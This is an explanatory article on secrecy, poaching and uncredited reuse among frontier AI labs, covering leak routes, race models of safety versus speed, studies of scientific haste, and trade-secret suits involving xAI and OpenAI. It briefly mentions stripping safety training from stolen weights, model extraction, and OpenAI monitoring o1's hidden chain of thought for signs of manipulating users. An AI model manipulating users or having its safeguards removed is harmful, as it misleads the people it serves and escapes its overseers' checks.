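# Secrecy, poaching and uncredited reuse among frontier AI laboratories

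## What laboratories keep secret and how it reaches rivals

Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They sell similar products and recruit from the same small community of researchers, and their models build on methods that Google researchers and others published in the 2010s. The laboratories have since become much more secretive about how they build their best models, but ideas still travel between them, sometimes without permission or credit.

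Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. Some companies give this file away, and their models are then called open-weight models. The know-how for producing good weights is a separate asset. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, uses the term algorithmic insights for the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Many insights save computing power, and a compute multiplier measures how much. A method with a multiplier of three needs a third of the computing power to reach the same performance.

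The law protects some of this as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection ends once the information becomes common knowledge, no matter how much the owner spent to discover it.

### What can be secret

A laboratory may keep its weights and insights secret. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage adds code and product plans to the list. Laboratories may also hide their training data, the capabilities of unreleased models, and the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem.

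Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easy an insight is to protect: its size and complexity, how many employees need it, where it is stored (a server, a slide, someone's memory), and whether outsiders can detect it by observing the product. They applied these properties only to insights. The table also applies them to the other items, and its entries are rough judgments.

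| Secret | Copying it | Remembering it | Inferring it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Simple for a thief with access, but the file is huge and can stay on guarded servers | Impossible | Very limited |
| Code | Easy; copies sit on many developers' machines | The idea, yes; tens of thousands of lines, no | Hard |
| Algorithmic insights | Easy; some fit in a few lines or a diagram | Often easy | Varies from obvious to invisible |
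| Training data | Possible but bulky | Sources and cleaning methods only | Partly, since much of it comes from the public internet |
| Chains of thought | Easy if users can see them | A few examples at most | Partly, from summaries and final answers |
| Plans | Easy; they are short documents | Easy | Partly, from hiring and purchases |
| Unreleased capabilities | Requires the unreleased weights | Staff easily remember that something worked | Hard until release |

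An insight can be very valuable and still be hard to protect. The attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, is among the most valuable insights in the field and also among the most compact. Participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call. RAND's earlier report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) makes it a fairly basic requirement to keep weights on servers and off laptops, but a laboratory cannot confine an idea that its researchers use every day in the same way.

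Stolen weights and stolen insights also benefit a thief in different ways. A thief can use stolen weights immediately and strip out the safety training, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. But the weights alone give limited help with building the next model. A stolen insight can improve every later model, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had no product to run, but could have made every subsequent language model more usable.

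Laboratories run models internally before releasing them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a foreign competitor who wanted to reach the front of the field would have to steal the internal model, since the public one arrives months later.

### The routes to a rival

Methods spread most widely when their owners choose to publish them. A paper with working code gives a method to every competitor at once. Rivals also learn which direction is worth pursuing when they see a new kind of model succeed after its launch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer the concept of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

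Laboratories also lose knowledge when employees leave. Training models relies partly on tacit knowledge, which documents do not capture, such as a sense of which promising ideas have already failed. Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, writes that people move between companies all the time and bring secrets with them. Confidentiality agreements give only limited protection, because former employees may not recognise that what they know is proprietary. Some employers therefore use garden leave, a paid period after resignation during which employees may not work for a competitor, so that their knowledge becomes outdated.

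An employee can also take files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a February 2025 US indictment in which prosecutors accused a Chinese national of uploading proprietary technical information from a large American technology company and leaving to start his own firm.

A rival can learn from a company's model just by sending it questions. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it is called adversarial distillation when a competitor does it without permission, usually against the terms of service. Brundage thinks companies can hardly defend against it without making their products less useful. Model extraction is more ambitious, because the attacker tries to work out the model's weights from its answers. Researchers with ordinary customer access have recovered one component of OpenAI models this way, but the security experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about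 how far the approach could go.

Secrets can also leak through conversation. AI researchers come from an academic culture that rewards open discussion, and at a conference dinner they may not know which technical details their employer regards as protected. Someone can exploit this deliberately through what intelligence officers call elicitation, which means steering a friendly conversation so that the other person volunteers the information. The essay *Lock Down the Labs*, from the series Situational Awareness, claims that a spy need only attend a San Francisco party or look through an office window. The essay is advocacy, and I know of no count of secrets lost at parties that would support or refute its claim.

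Finally, a rival may reach the same method or result without access to the earlier work. This is called independent rediscovery, and it limits the value of any secret. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, others for years. Brundage estimates that the leading company is no more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Secrets leaking quickly could explain such a short lead, but so could several capable teams working on the same problems from the same published research.

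The RAND study consulted 20 specialists, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, about which methods of attack were feasible for which attackers. The specialists worried most about routes that involve people. They rated the risk from former employees as real even where the attacker was one person with a few days and $1,000 to spend. These ratings are opinions about what could happen and do not measure how often it does.

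### Four acts that people call copying

Using published work with credit is ordinary science. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model and cites *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. OpenAI earned a great deal from Google's idea, but that does not make the use improper.

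Using open work without credit violates scholarly norms but is usually legal, unless a patent covers the method or a licence requires attribution. The uncredited researcher loses reputation, which in research also means jobs and funding. Secrecy makes these disputes harder to settle, because a researcher who never published has trouble proving that she was first. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, lists as a concern that researchers who withhold a discovery for safety reasons could lose professional credit for it.

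Breaking a contract wrongs the other party, even if the information involved isn't secret. A customer who trains a competing model on answers it paid for may violate the laboratory's terms of service, even though the laboratory sent it those answers. The terms generally don't bind an outsider who never accepted them.

Misappropriation is the legal term for stealing a secret. It covers the wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use of a trade secret, and courts apply the legal test case by case. An engineer who downloads confidential files for a new employer probably both misappropriates a trade secret and breaks an employment contract. Hiring that engineer is not in itself misappropriation or a breach of contract, and a company that independently rediscovers a rival's method has done nothing wrong under any of the four headings.

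### From open publication to hidden reasoning, 2017–2024

In June 2017 Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, published practically everything a competitor would need to reproduce their models. "Attention Is All You Need" gives the equations, the dimensions of each layer, the learning-rate formula, an estimate of the total computation and a link to the code. It also names the training data (about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German) and the hardware, a single machine with eight graphics chips, on which the larger model trained for three and a half days. A footnote records what each author contributed. The paper doesn't explain why they published these details, presumably because nobody expected an explanation.

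OpenAI took the next step on 14 February 2019, when *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion weights. The company released a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It cited "concerns about large language models being used to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language" and quoted its own charter, which had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". It did not give competition as a reason. In May the company adopted what it called staged release, gradually publishing larger versions so that people could study the effects of each. MIT Technology Review put the first version at 8 per cent of the full size and the second at roughly a quarter.

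OpenAI had conceded from the start that others could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit their number at first and gain time for discussion. Others soon built similar models. The timeline in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* includes one of these, GROVER, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that by the time of the follow-up OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. These groups had OpenAI's paper to work from, so I would not call this independent rediscovery. It shows that withholding a file gives a company little protection after it has described the method.

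With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the method too. The technical report discloses that the model is a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It contains nothing further on architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". The report also omits the figures needed to repeat its forecast of GPT-4's final error. OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, relating a model's prediction error L to its training computation C. They used models with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation and report that the curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. But their graph shows computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, and they printed no values for a, b and c.

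OpenAI attached a long system card, a document describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It also promised to share further technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

The fourth step was to hide part of the model's own output. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and announced that users would see only a model-written summary of the chain of thought. It cited "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". The last reason depends on monitorability, which is how far a chain of thought lets an overseer, in this case OpenAI, see what the model is doing and why. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the chain of thought for signs of, say, manipulation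 of the user. The text therefore had to reflect what the model was really doing, so OpenAI could not train the model to keep it polite or compliant with policy. The resulting raw text may contain things the company does not want users to see. OpenAI admitted that the decision had disadvantages. The software developer Simon Willison disliked it, and in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* he took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on o1's reasoning.

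OpenAI's stated reasons went from misuse alone, to competition alongside safety, to competition as one item in a list of three. The evidence for a trend is limited, because three of the four documents come from one company and public knowledge of Google DeepMind's later publication rules comes mainly from insiders. The stated reasons are also hard to test, because a firm worried about either misuse or rivals would have left the same details out of the GPT-4 report. The Partnership on AI had warned that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

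### Why the evidence differs in strength

The routes leave different traces. A download shows up in an access log, which a court can examine with witnesses under oath, whereas a remark at a dinner usually leaves no record. Court files are therefore good evidence about the cases that reach a judge, but those cases are not representative. When a laboratory reports that a rival has copied its model, it relies on usage logs that outsiders cannot normally inspect, and it has an interest in the conclusion. Employment data show that a researcher changed companies but not what she told her new colleagues. Insiders can describe the rules they worked under, though each has seen only part of the industry and some have a quarrel with a former employer. Statistical estimates can track how fast rivals catch up, but a leak and an independent rediscovery may produce the same curve. Economists can model what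 laboratories would do under stated assumptions, but the results are only as good as those assumptions. A laboratory's own publications, including its safety documents, are reliable evidence of what it chose to disclose and when, but they give only the motives it chose to state.

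## Economic models of secrecy and racing

Knowledge of a method is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge its value until she knows it, and once she knows it she has no reason to pay. Arrow (1962) described this problem, now called the disclosure paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. A laboratory with a better training method is therefore more likely to use it in its own products than to sell it, but it still has to decide whether to publish, patent or conceal it.

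A patent avoids the paradox, because the owner can describe the method to everyone and still forbid them to use it. But the owner has to detect infringement, which is hard when competitors train their models inside their own data centres. Publishing without a patent can also benefit a lab. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that rivals need time to copy and implement even a free idea, and that researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

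Suppose a method earns its owner an extra $10 million a month as long as no rival uses it, and becomes obsolete after 24 months.

- If the laboratory publishes, rivals take two months to copy the method, so it earns $20 million. Easier recruitment is worth another $30 million.
- If it patents, it gets the same $50 million and pays $20 million in legal costs. It also keeps some share of the $220 million that the method could earn in the remaining 22 months. The share is half if infringement is easy to prove and 5 per cent if it is hard.
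- If it conceals, it earns $10 million a month until rivals rediscover the method.

| Payoff in $ million, if rivals would rediscover the method after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Patent, infringement easy to prove | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Patent, infringement hard to prove | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Conceal | 30 | 60 | 120 | 180 |

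Concealment beats publication if rediscovery takes more than five months, and it beats even the strong patent if rediscovery takes more than 14. In practice the rows are linked. If outsiders can recognise a method by using the product, rivals will copy it soon and the owner can prove it, which favours a patent. If the method leaves no trace in the product, a patent is nearly worthless and secrecy lasts longer.

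Leaks also affect whether secrecy is worthwhile. If a departing employee would cut the time the secret lasts from 12 months to four, concealment earns $40 million instead of $120 million, and the laboratory would have done better to publish. It would also pay up to $80 million to prevent the leak, which helps explain why companies spend money on garden leave and lawsuits.

The table leaves out the cost to everyone else, since rivals spend money rediscovering what somebody already knows. It also leaves out how rivals react to news. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model firms that divide their resources between developing a product with the technology they have and looking for a faster one. When firms can see each other's technology, they respond to a rival's discovery by putting more into development. A patent or a paper may therefore make a competitor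 speed up even if the competitor never uses the method. Stronger patent rights do not necessarily lead to more disclosure, according to *Preemption Games with Private Information*, a theoretical paper on races in which firms keep their progress secret.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team chooses how careful to be. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

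A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions, in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; only their own; or everyone's. They thought the first condition was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not which routes would lead to advanced AI.

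With two teams and public information, the result follows from a few lines of algebra. Δ is the leader's capability advantage and s is its safety level.

1. To overtake, the laggard has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with about that probability, so overtaking is worth s − Δ.
2. If the laggard stands aside, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. Standing aside is worth s(1 − e).
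3. The laggard stands aside if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wins at any safety level up to Δ/e, and it prefers the highest of these because a disaster would hurt it too. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive the same expression as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They add that the laggard's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, which is just low enough that the leader would lose if it became any safer.

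With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The laggard would get 0.2 from overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from standing aside, so it gains nothing by racing. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win at 0.3 and get 0.3, more than the 0.25 from standing aside. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. To be completely safe, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 when enmity is 0.5, and a lead of 1 when enmity is 1.

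### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk over all the capabilities two teams might have. Here are the results for two settings.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The more capable team still wins, but each team has to put its own chance at one half, and at these settings it expects to lose as much as it gains from a small cut in safety. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety. Such a team wins only if the other team is also weak, which quickly becomes rarer as μ grows, so doubling μ can cut the risk to a quarter. When teams know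 both capabilities, they cut safety whenever the two are close, even if both teams are strong, so doubling μ only roughly halves the risk.

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* summarises this as more information increasing the danger. The second row is an exception, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the text that public information can be safer than private when enmity and μ are low.

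Emery-Xu and colleagues found a larger exception when they added chance to the original model, in which the team with the higher score always wins. In their version, a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 5 and more than 99 per cent when m is 50.

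They confirmed that complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information. Public information was riskier than private information only when m was high; in their main simulation, with enmity of 0.9, the ranking switched at m = 6. When m is high, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race, so two evenly matched teams that can see each other have a strong reason to cut corners. When m is lower, luck matters more and the same cut gains them little, so both quickly become more careful. Under private information, the danger comes mainly from teams that think they are weak, and those teams respond less to a change in m.

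Their historical cases suggest that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have prevented the build-up. But when the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its progress by launching Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project that he had been content to run slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked four cases to match four combinations of gap and information, so the cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

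### Progress, techniques and safety practice

In these models, information means knowledge of how capable a rival is. Announcements and leaked benchmark results convey this knowledge, and its effect depends on how close the race is and how much luck it involves. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that each receive some private evidence about a risky project and compete to invest first. In this model, rules that push all firms to disclose equally can backfire, especially when competition is severe.

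A leaked technique, by contrast, makes the laggard more capable. Suppose a researcher changes employer and brings a method that halves the lead in the worked example, from 0.2 to 0.1. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety drops from 0.4 to 0.2. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, also links catching up to danger, because when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard avoids a risky technology unless it draws level with the leader. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap increases the risk if enmity is high, presumably because a hostile laggard with little chance of winning safely will gamble.

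Deliberately sharing a technique may have a better result than losing it, because sharing can also reduce enmity. If the transfer that halved the lead also halved enmity, to 0.25, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a bargain of this kind, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. A laggard that gets the technique through poaching or copying makes no such promise.

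If a laboratory shares a safety method, its rivals can reach the same level of safety while giving up less performance. Bostrom thinks such sharing is clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else. Learning how a rival behaves is less clearly helpful, because in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that badly wants to avoid disaster still chooses less safety when its rival is careless than when its rival is careful. But competitors who cannot see each other's safety practices cannot check whether the other side is keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that such agreements need.

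### The arguments over openness

Bostrom's best case for secrecy concerns the last stage before extremely advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose developers can finish the controls for such a system only after building it, and the work takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do it, but one with only a month's lead would fall behind. If there are enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the controls. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to safeguards that reduce performance, for example by making an AI run a hundred times slower.

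This argument holds only if secrecy preserves a lead and the leader uses that lead for safety. The first condition is doubtful. If the leading company is a few months ahead of its closest competitor, as Brundage estimates, it could not pause for six months without losing its lead. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI leads are too short-lived to justify giving up safety rules for speed, and reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second condition may also fail, because a leader is free to use its extra months to get further ahead.

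The case for openness rests partly on outside help. Secrecy prevents outsiders from making a system either safer or more powerful, but Bostrom suggests that safety loses more. Developers get much more objective feedback about what their system can do than about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking about safety can survive longer inside a closed group. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it and no single company captures the gain. And openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, a response to the debate about openness, Krakovna (2016) regards the fear of concentrated power as justified.

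Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods, goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. For scientific results and code, he thought timing mattered. Publishing them early does little harm if the ideas would have spread anyway before the dangerous stage, so a project could start open and close later. But if a project can close when the stakes rise, competitors can't rely on its early openness as a promise to share the benefits. OpenAI later moved from open to closed in roughly this way.

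His safety argument for secrecy therefore applies to techniques and code, but not to a laboratory's safety methods or governance.

### Haste in scientific races

Scientists also compete to be first, and economists have measured how this affects their work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) begins with a model of scientists who cannot see each other's progress. Each scientist decides how much to invest in getting a project started, and then how long to let it mature. Working longer improves the results but increases the risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush the most important projects and execute them worst.

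Hill and Stein tested the prediction on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. It records when teams did their work and includes objective measures of quality, such as resolution. They estimated each structure's potential from facts that scientists knew in advance, and compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were four percentage points more likely to be part of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

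Hill and Stein adjusted for complexity, in case important proteins are harder to work on, and the results barely changed. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive US federal funding to cover a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker among these groups, as expected if competition causes the lower quality. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be very competitive.

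Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these experiments have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. Haste may do more harm in AI, because a company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Scientists also overestimate how much they would lose if a rival published first, and how likely that is. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races and found that the losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations, or 44 per cent of the two papers' total. The structural biologists they surveyed expected a loss of 59 per cent, and put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent.

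A misjudgement of that size can change a decision. Suppose an extra month makes a paper 10 per cent better but raises the chance of coming second from 20 to 40 per cent. If coming second reduces the reward by 21 per cent, waiting raises the expected payoff from 0.96 to 1.01. If a scientist believes the reduction is 59 per cent, waiting seems to lower the payoff from 0.88 to 0.84, so she rushes. Leaders of AI laboratories may also exaggerate how much they would lose by coming second, though these studies did not examine them.

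Hill and Stein describe secrecy as a reason for intense competition, since nobody gives up when no team can visibly pull ahead. This can be reconciled with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance makes a race safe, because the safest teams in their model do not know even their own capability. Scientists know how far they have got and are ignorant only about their rivals, so they are closer to the condition of private information, in which weak teams take more risks.

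### How well the assumptions fit AI laboratories

The basic trade-off between safety and performance is realistic. Testing delays a release, and safety research takes staff and computing power that could have gone into performance. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that every unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. That is too strict, because reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model more useful as well as better behaved.

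The models also assume that each team knows exactly how safe it is. A real laboratory cannot choose a precise level of risk, such as a 40 per cent chance of disaster, and if Bostrom is right about wishful thinking, it may believe it is far safer than it is. It could then unintentionally take larger risks than the equations predict.

The assumption of a single race with one winner has fit AI development poorly so far. Laboratories release one model after another, and a company that loses one round stays in business and keeps running risky systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each team bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but has less influence on overall safety, so it becomes less careful. In the version of their model with no information and maximum enmity, weighting both teams equally can halve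 the safety level each one chooses.

Laboratories fall somewhere between the private and public information conditions, because they know roughly what their competitors have released but not what they are running internally. Decisiveness probably varies with the type of research. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and OpenAI's success in forecasting GPT-4's final error from much smaller models suggests that ordinary scaling is fairly predictable. The search for a new kind of model involves more luck. If so, revealing progress would be more dangerous in a race to improve existing technology than in a race to find a new kind of model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify.

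The two race models fit AI laboratories worst in how they treat the lead. Both assign each team's capability randomly and independently, and no knowledge passes between teams while they compete. AI laboratories hire each other's researchers, read each other's papers and train on each other's outputs, so a leader's advantage depends partly on how well it keeps its secrets. A leak shortens the life of a secret in the payoff table and reduces Δ in the race model. A laboratory deciding how much to spend on secrecy and on safety faces both effects, but neither race model includes that choice.

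## Court cases over departing staff

A laboratory that loses a method to a departing employee can ask a court to stop the new employer from using it. In the United States it can sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Plaintiffs filed 1,552 federal trade-secret cases in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024, according to figures from the legal-data firm Lex Machina, cited in a Mondaq comparison of two lawsuits against OpenAI.

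The court disputes between AI companies have produced many allegations, a few admissions and almost no findings, and these differ greatly in reliability. The allegations in a complaint have not yet been tested. The defendant may admit some of them in its formal answer, and these admissions are fairly trustworthy because they mostly help the other side. A finding is what a judge or jury decides after weighing evidence.

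### The legal test

To win under the Act, a company has to prove three things.

1. The information was a trade secret. It was valuable, the owner had taken reasonable measures to protect it, and competitors could not easily work it out by proper means such as reverse engineering.
2. The defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret.
3. The defendant did so wrongfully. Acquiring a secret is wrongful if the defendant knows, or has reason to know, that it came through improper means, such as theft, bribery or persuading someone to break a duty of confidentiality. Disclosing or using it without consent is wrongful if the defendant obtained it improperly. It is also wrongful if the defendant had reason to know that it came from someone who had done so, or who owed the owner a duty to keep it secret.

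Suppose an engineer copies a confidential training recipe to her own drive and joins a competitor. She has wrongfully acquired a secret even if she never opens the file again. Showing it to her new colleagues is disclosure. If they train a model with it, that is use, and their employer may be liable if they had reason to know where it came from. If she leaves the recipe behind and relies on her skill as an engineer, her new employer has done nothing wrong.

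In January 2026 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed a claim by a woman who said that OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she had developed while using its public AI tool. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that she had not taken reasonable measures to protect her ideas, because she had voluntarily given them to a company with no duty to keep them confidential.

Workers may take their general skills to a new employer. Under the Act, a court may not stop someone from taking a job, and it may place conditions on the job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows. California is stricter and voids non-compete clauses. In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a California appeal court said that suing a former employee for using his own knowledge would amount to "retroactively imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete". Apple, the defendant, benefited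 from the rule.

Skills are hard to separate from secrets in AI research, and a court may find this even harder than the researcher does. For example, knowing how to stabilise a training run is a skill, but the exact settings that one laboratory uses may be a secret.

### xAI against Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. He had joined in early 2024 and was one of about 20 early engineers on Grok. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* reports xAI's account. Li sold $4.7 million of his xAI shares early in the summer and then persuaded the company to buy another $2.2 million. xAI alleges that on the day the cash became available, he renamed and compressed confidential documents and copied them from his work laptop to a personal system. It also alleges that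 he deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, on 28 July, and signed a statement, which xAI says was false, that he had returned or deleted everything.

xAI also claims that Li admitted the theft and the attempt to hide it, both orally and in a handwritten document. Such a document would be strong evidence against him if it is genuine and he wrote it freely. But the public knows of it through xAI's complaint, so for now it is an allegation that an admission exists. Li did not respond to the newspaper.

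In early September 2025 the court temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files had been deleted. Judges issue such orders to prevent harm while a case continues, before anyone has proved the facts. OpenAI later admitted that it had withdrawn its job offer to Li, and both companies agree that he never started work there.

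### xAI against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025. It claimed that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees to get access to its secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025), xAI said that OpenAI had picked out Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, because they had access to its code, and had enticed them with generous pay to steal it.

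OpenAI (2025) filed its answer eight days later. It denied any wrongdoing of its own and said it lacked the knowledge to admit or deny most of what the engineers had allegedly done at xAI.

| xAI's allegation | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| A recruiter sent Li a link to cloud storage the day before he copied the code | Admits sending a link, but says it led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, to which Li could not upload anything |
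| Li presented xAI's confidential information at an interview on 13 July | Denies that he gave OpenAI a presentation that day |
| Li accepted a job at OpenAI | Admits sending an offer on 28 July, which Li accepted by 1 August, and later revoking it |
| Fraiture moved source code to a personal laptop | Admits hiring him, denies encouraging him to take code or receiving any |
| A senior finance executive left in a "corrupt bargain" to exploit xAI's information | Admits hiring him, but says he left over unlawful conduct at xAI and had no contact with OpenAI until weeks later |

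If xAI is right that Li copied the files three days before he resigned, the dates OpenAI admitted place the copying on 25 July, before OpenAI had sent him a formal offer. That does not rule out an earlier informal promise, because OpenAI also admitted that it was already in contact with him about a job that month.

OpenAI said that it requires new employees to agree not to bring confidential information from previous jobs. It also questioned how well xAI protects its own secrets, claiming that xAI's staff use personal messaging apps for work and that xAI has sometimes kept sending company information to people's phones after they left. If a court accepted this, xAI might have trouble showing that it took reasonable measures to keep its information secret, as trade secret law requires.

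Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026, but allowed xAI to file an amended complaint. At this stage, a US judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote, as North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports. xAI had described employees who took files and then left for OpenAI, but it had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI asked them to take the files or that they used the files there. Lin did say that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of the former employees, according to MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026).

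xAI asked for a six-month pause to find more evidence. Lin refused because a plaintiff must investigate before it sues. Her answer follows ordinary procedure, but it leaves companies in xAI's position with a problem. The evidence of what a rival did with stolen information is mostly inside the rival, and a plaintiff often cannot get at it until its complaint has survived a motion to dismiss.

In its amended complaint, xAI relied mainly on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, xAI said OpenAI had a motive because it was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, the work a laboratory does on a model after its initial training on large amounts of data. Li knew how xAI had handled both for Grok 4, the model it released in July 2025.

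Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to try again. Mondaq's analysis of the order identifies two separate faults.

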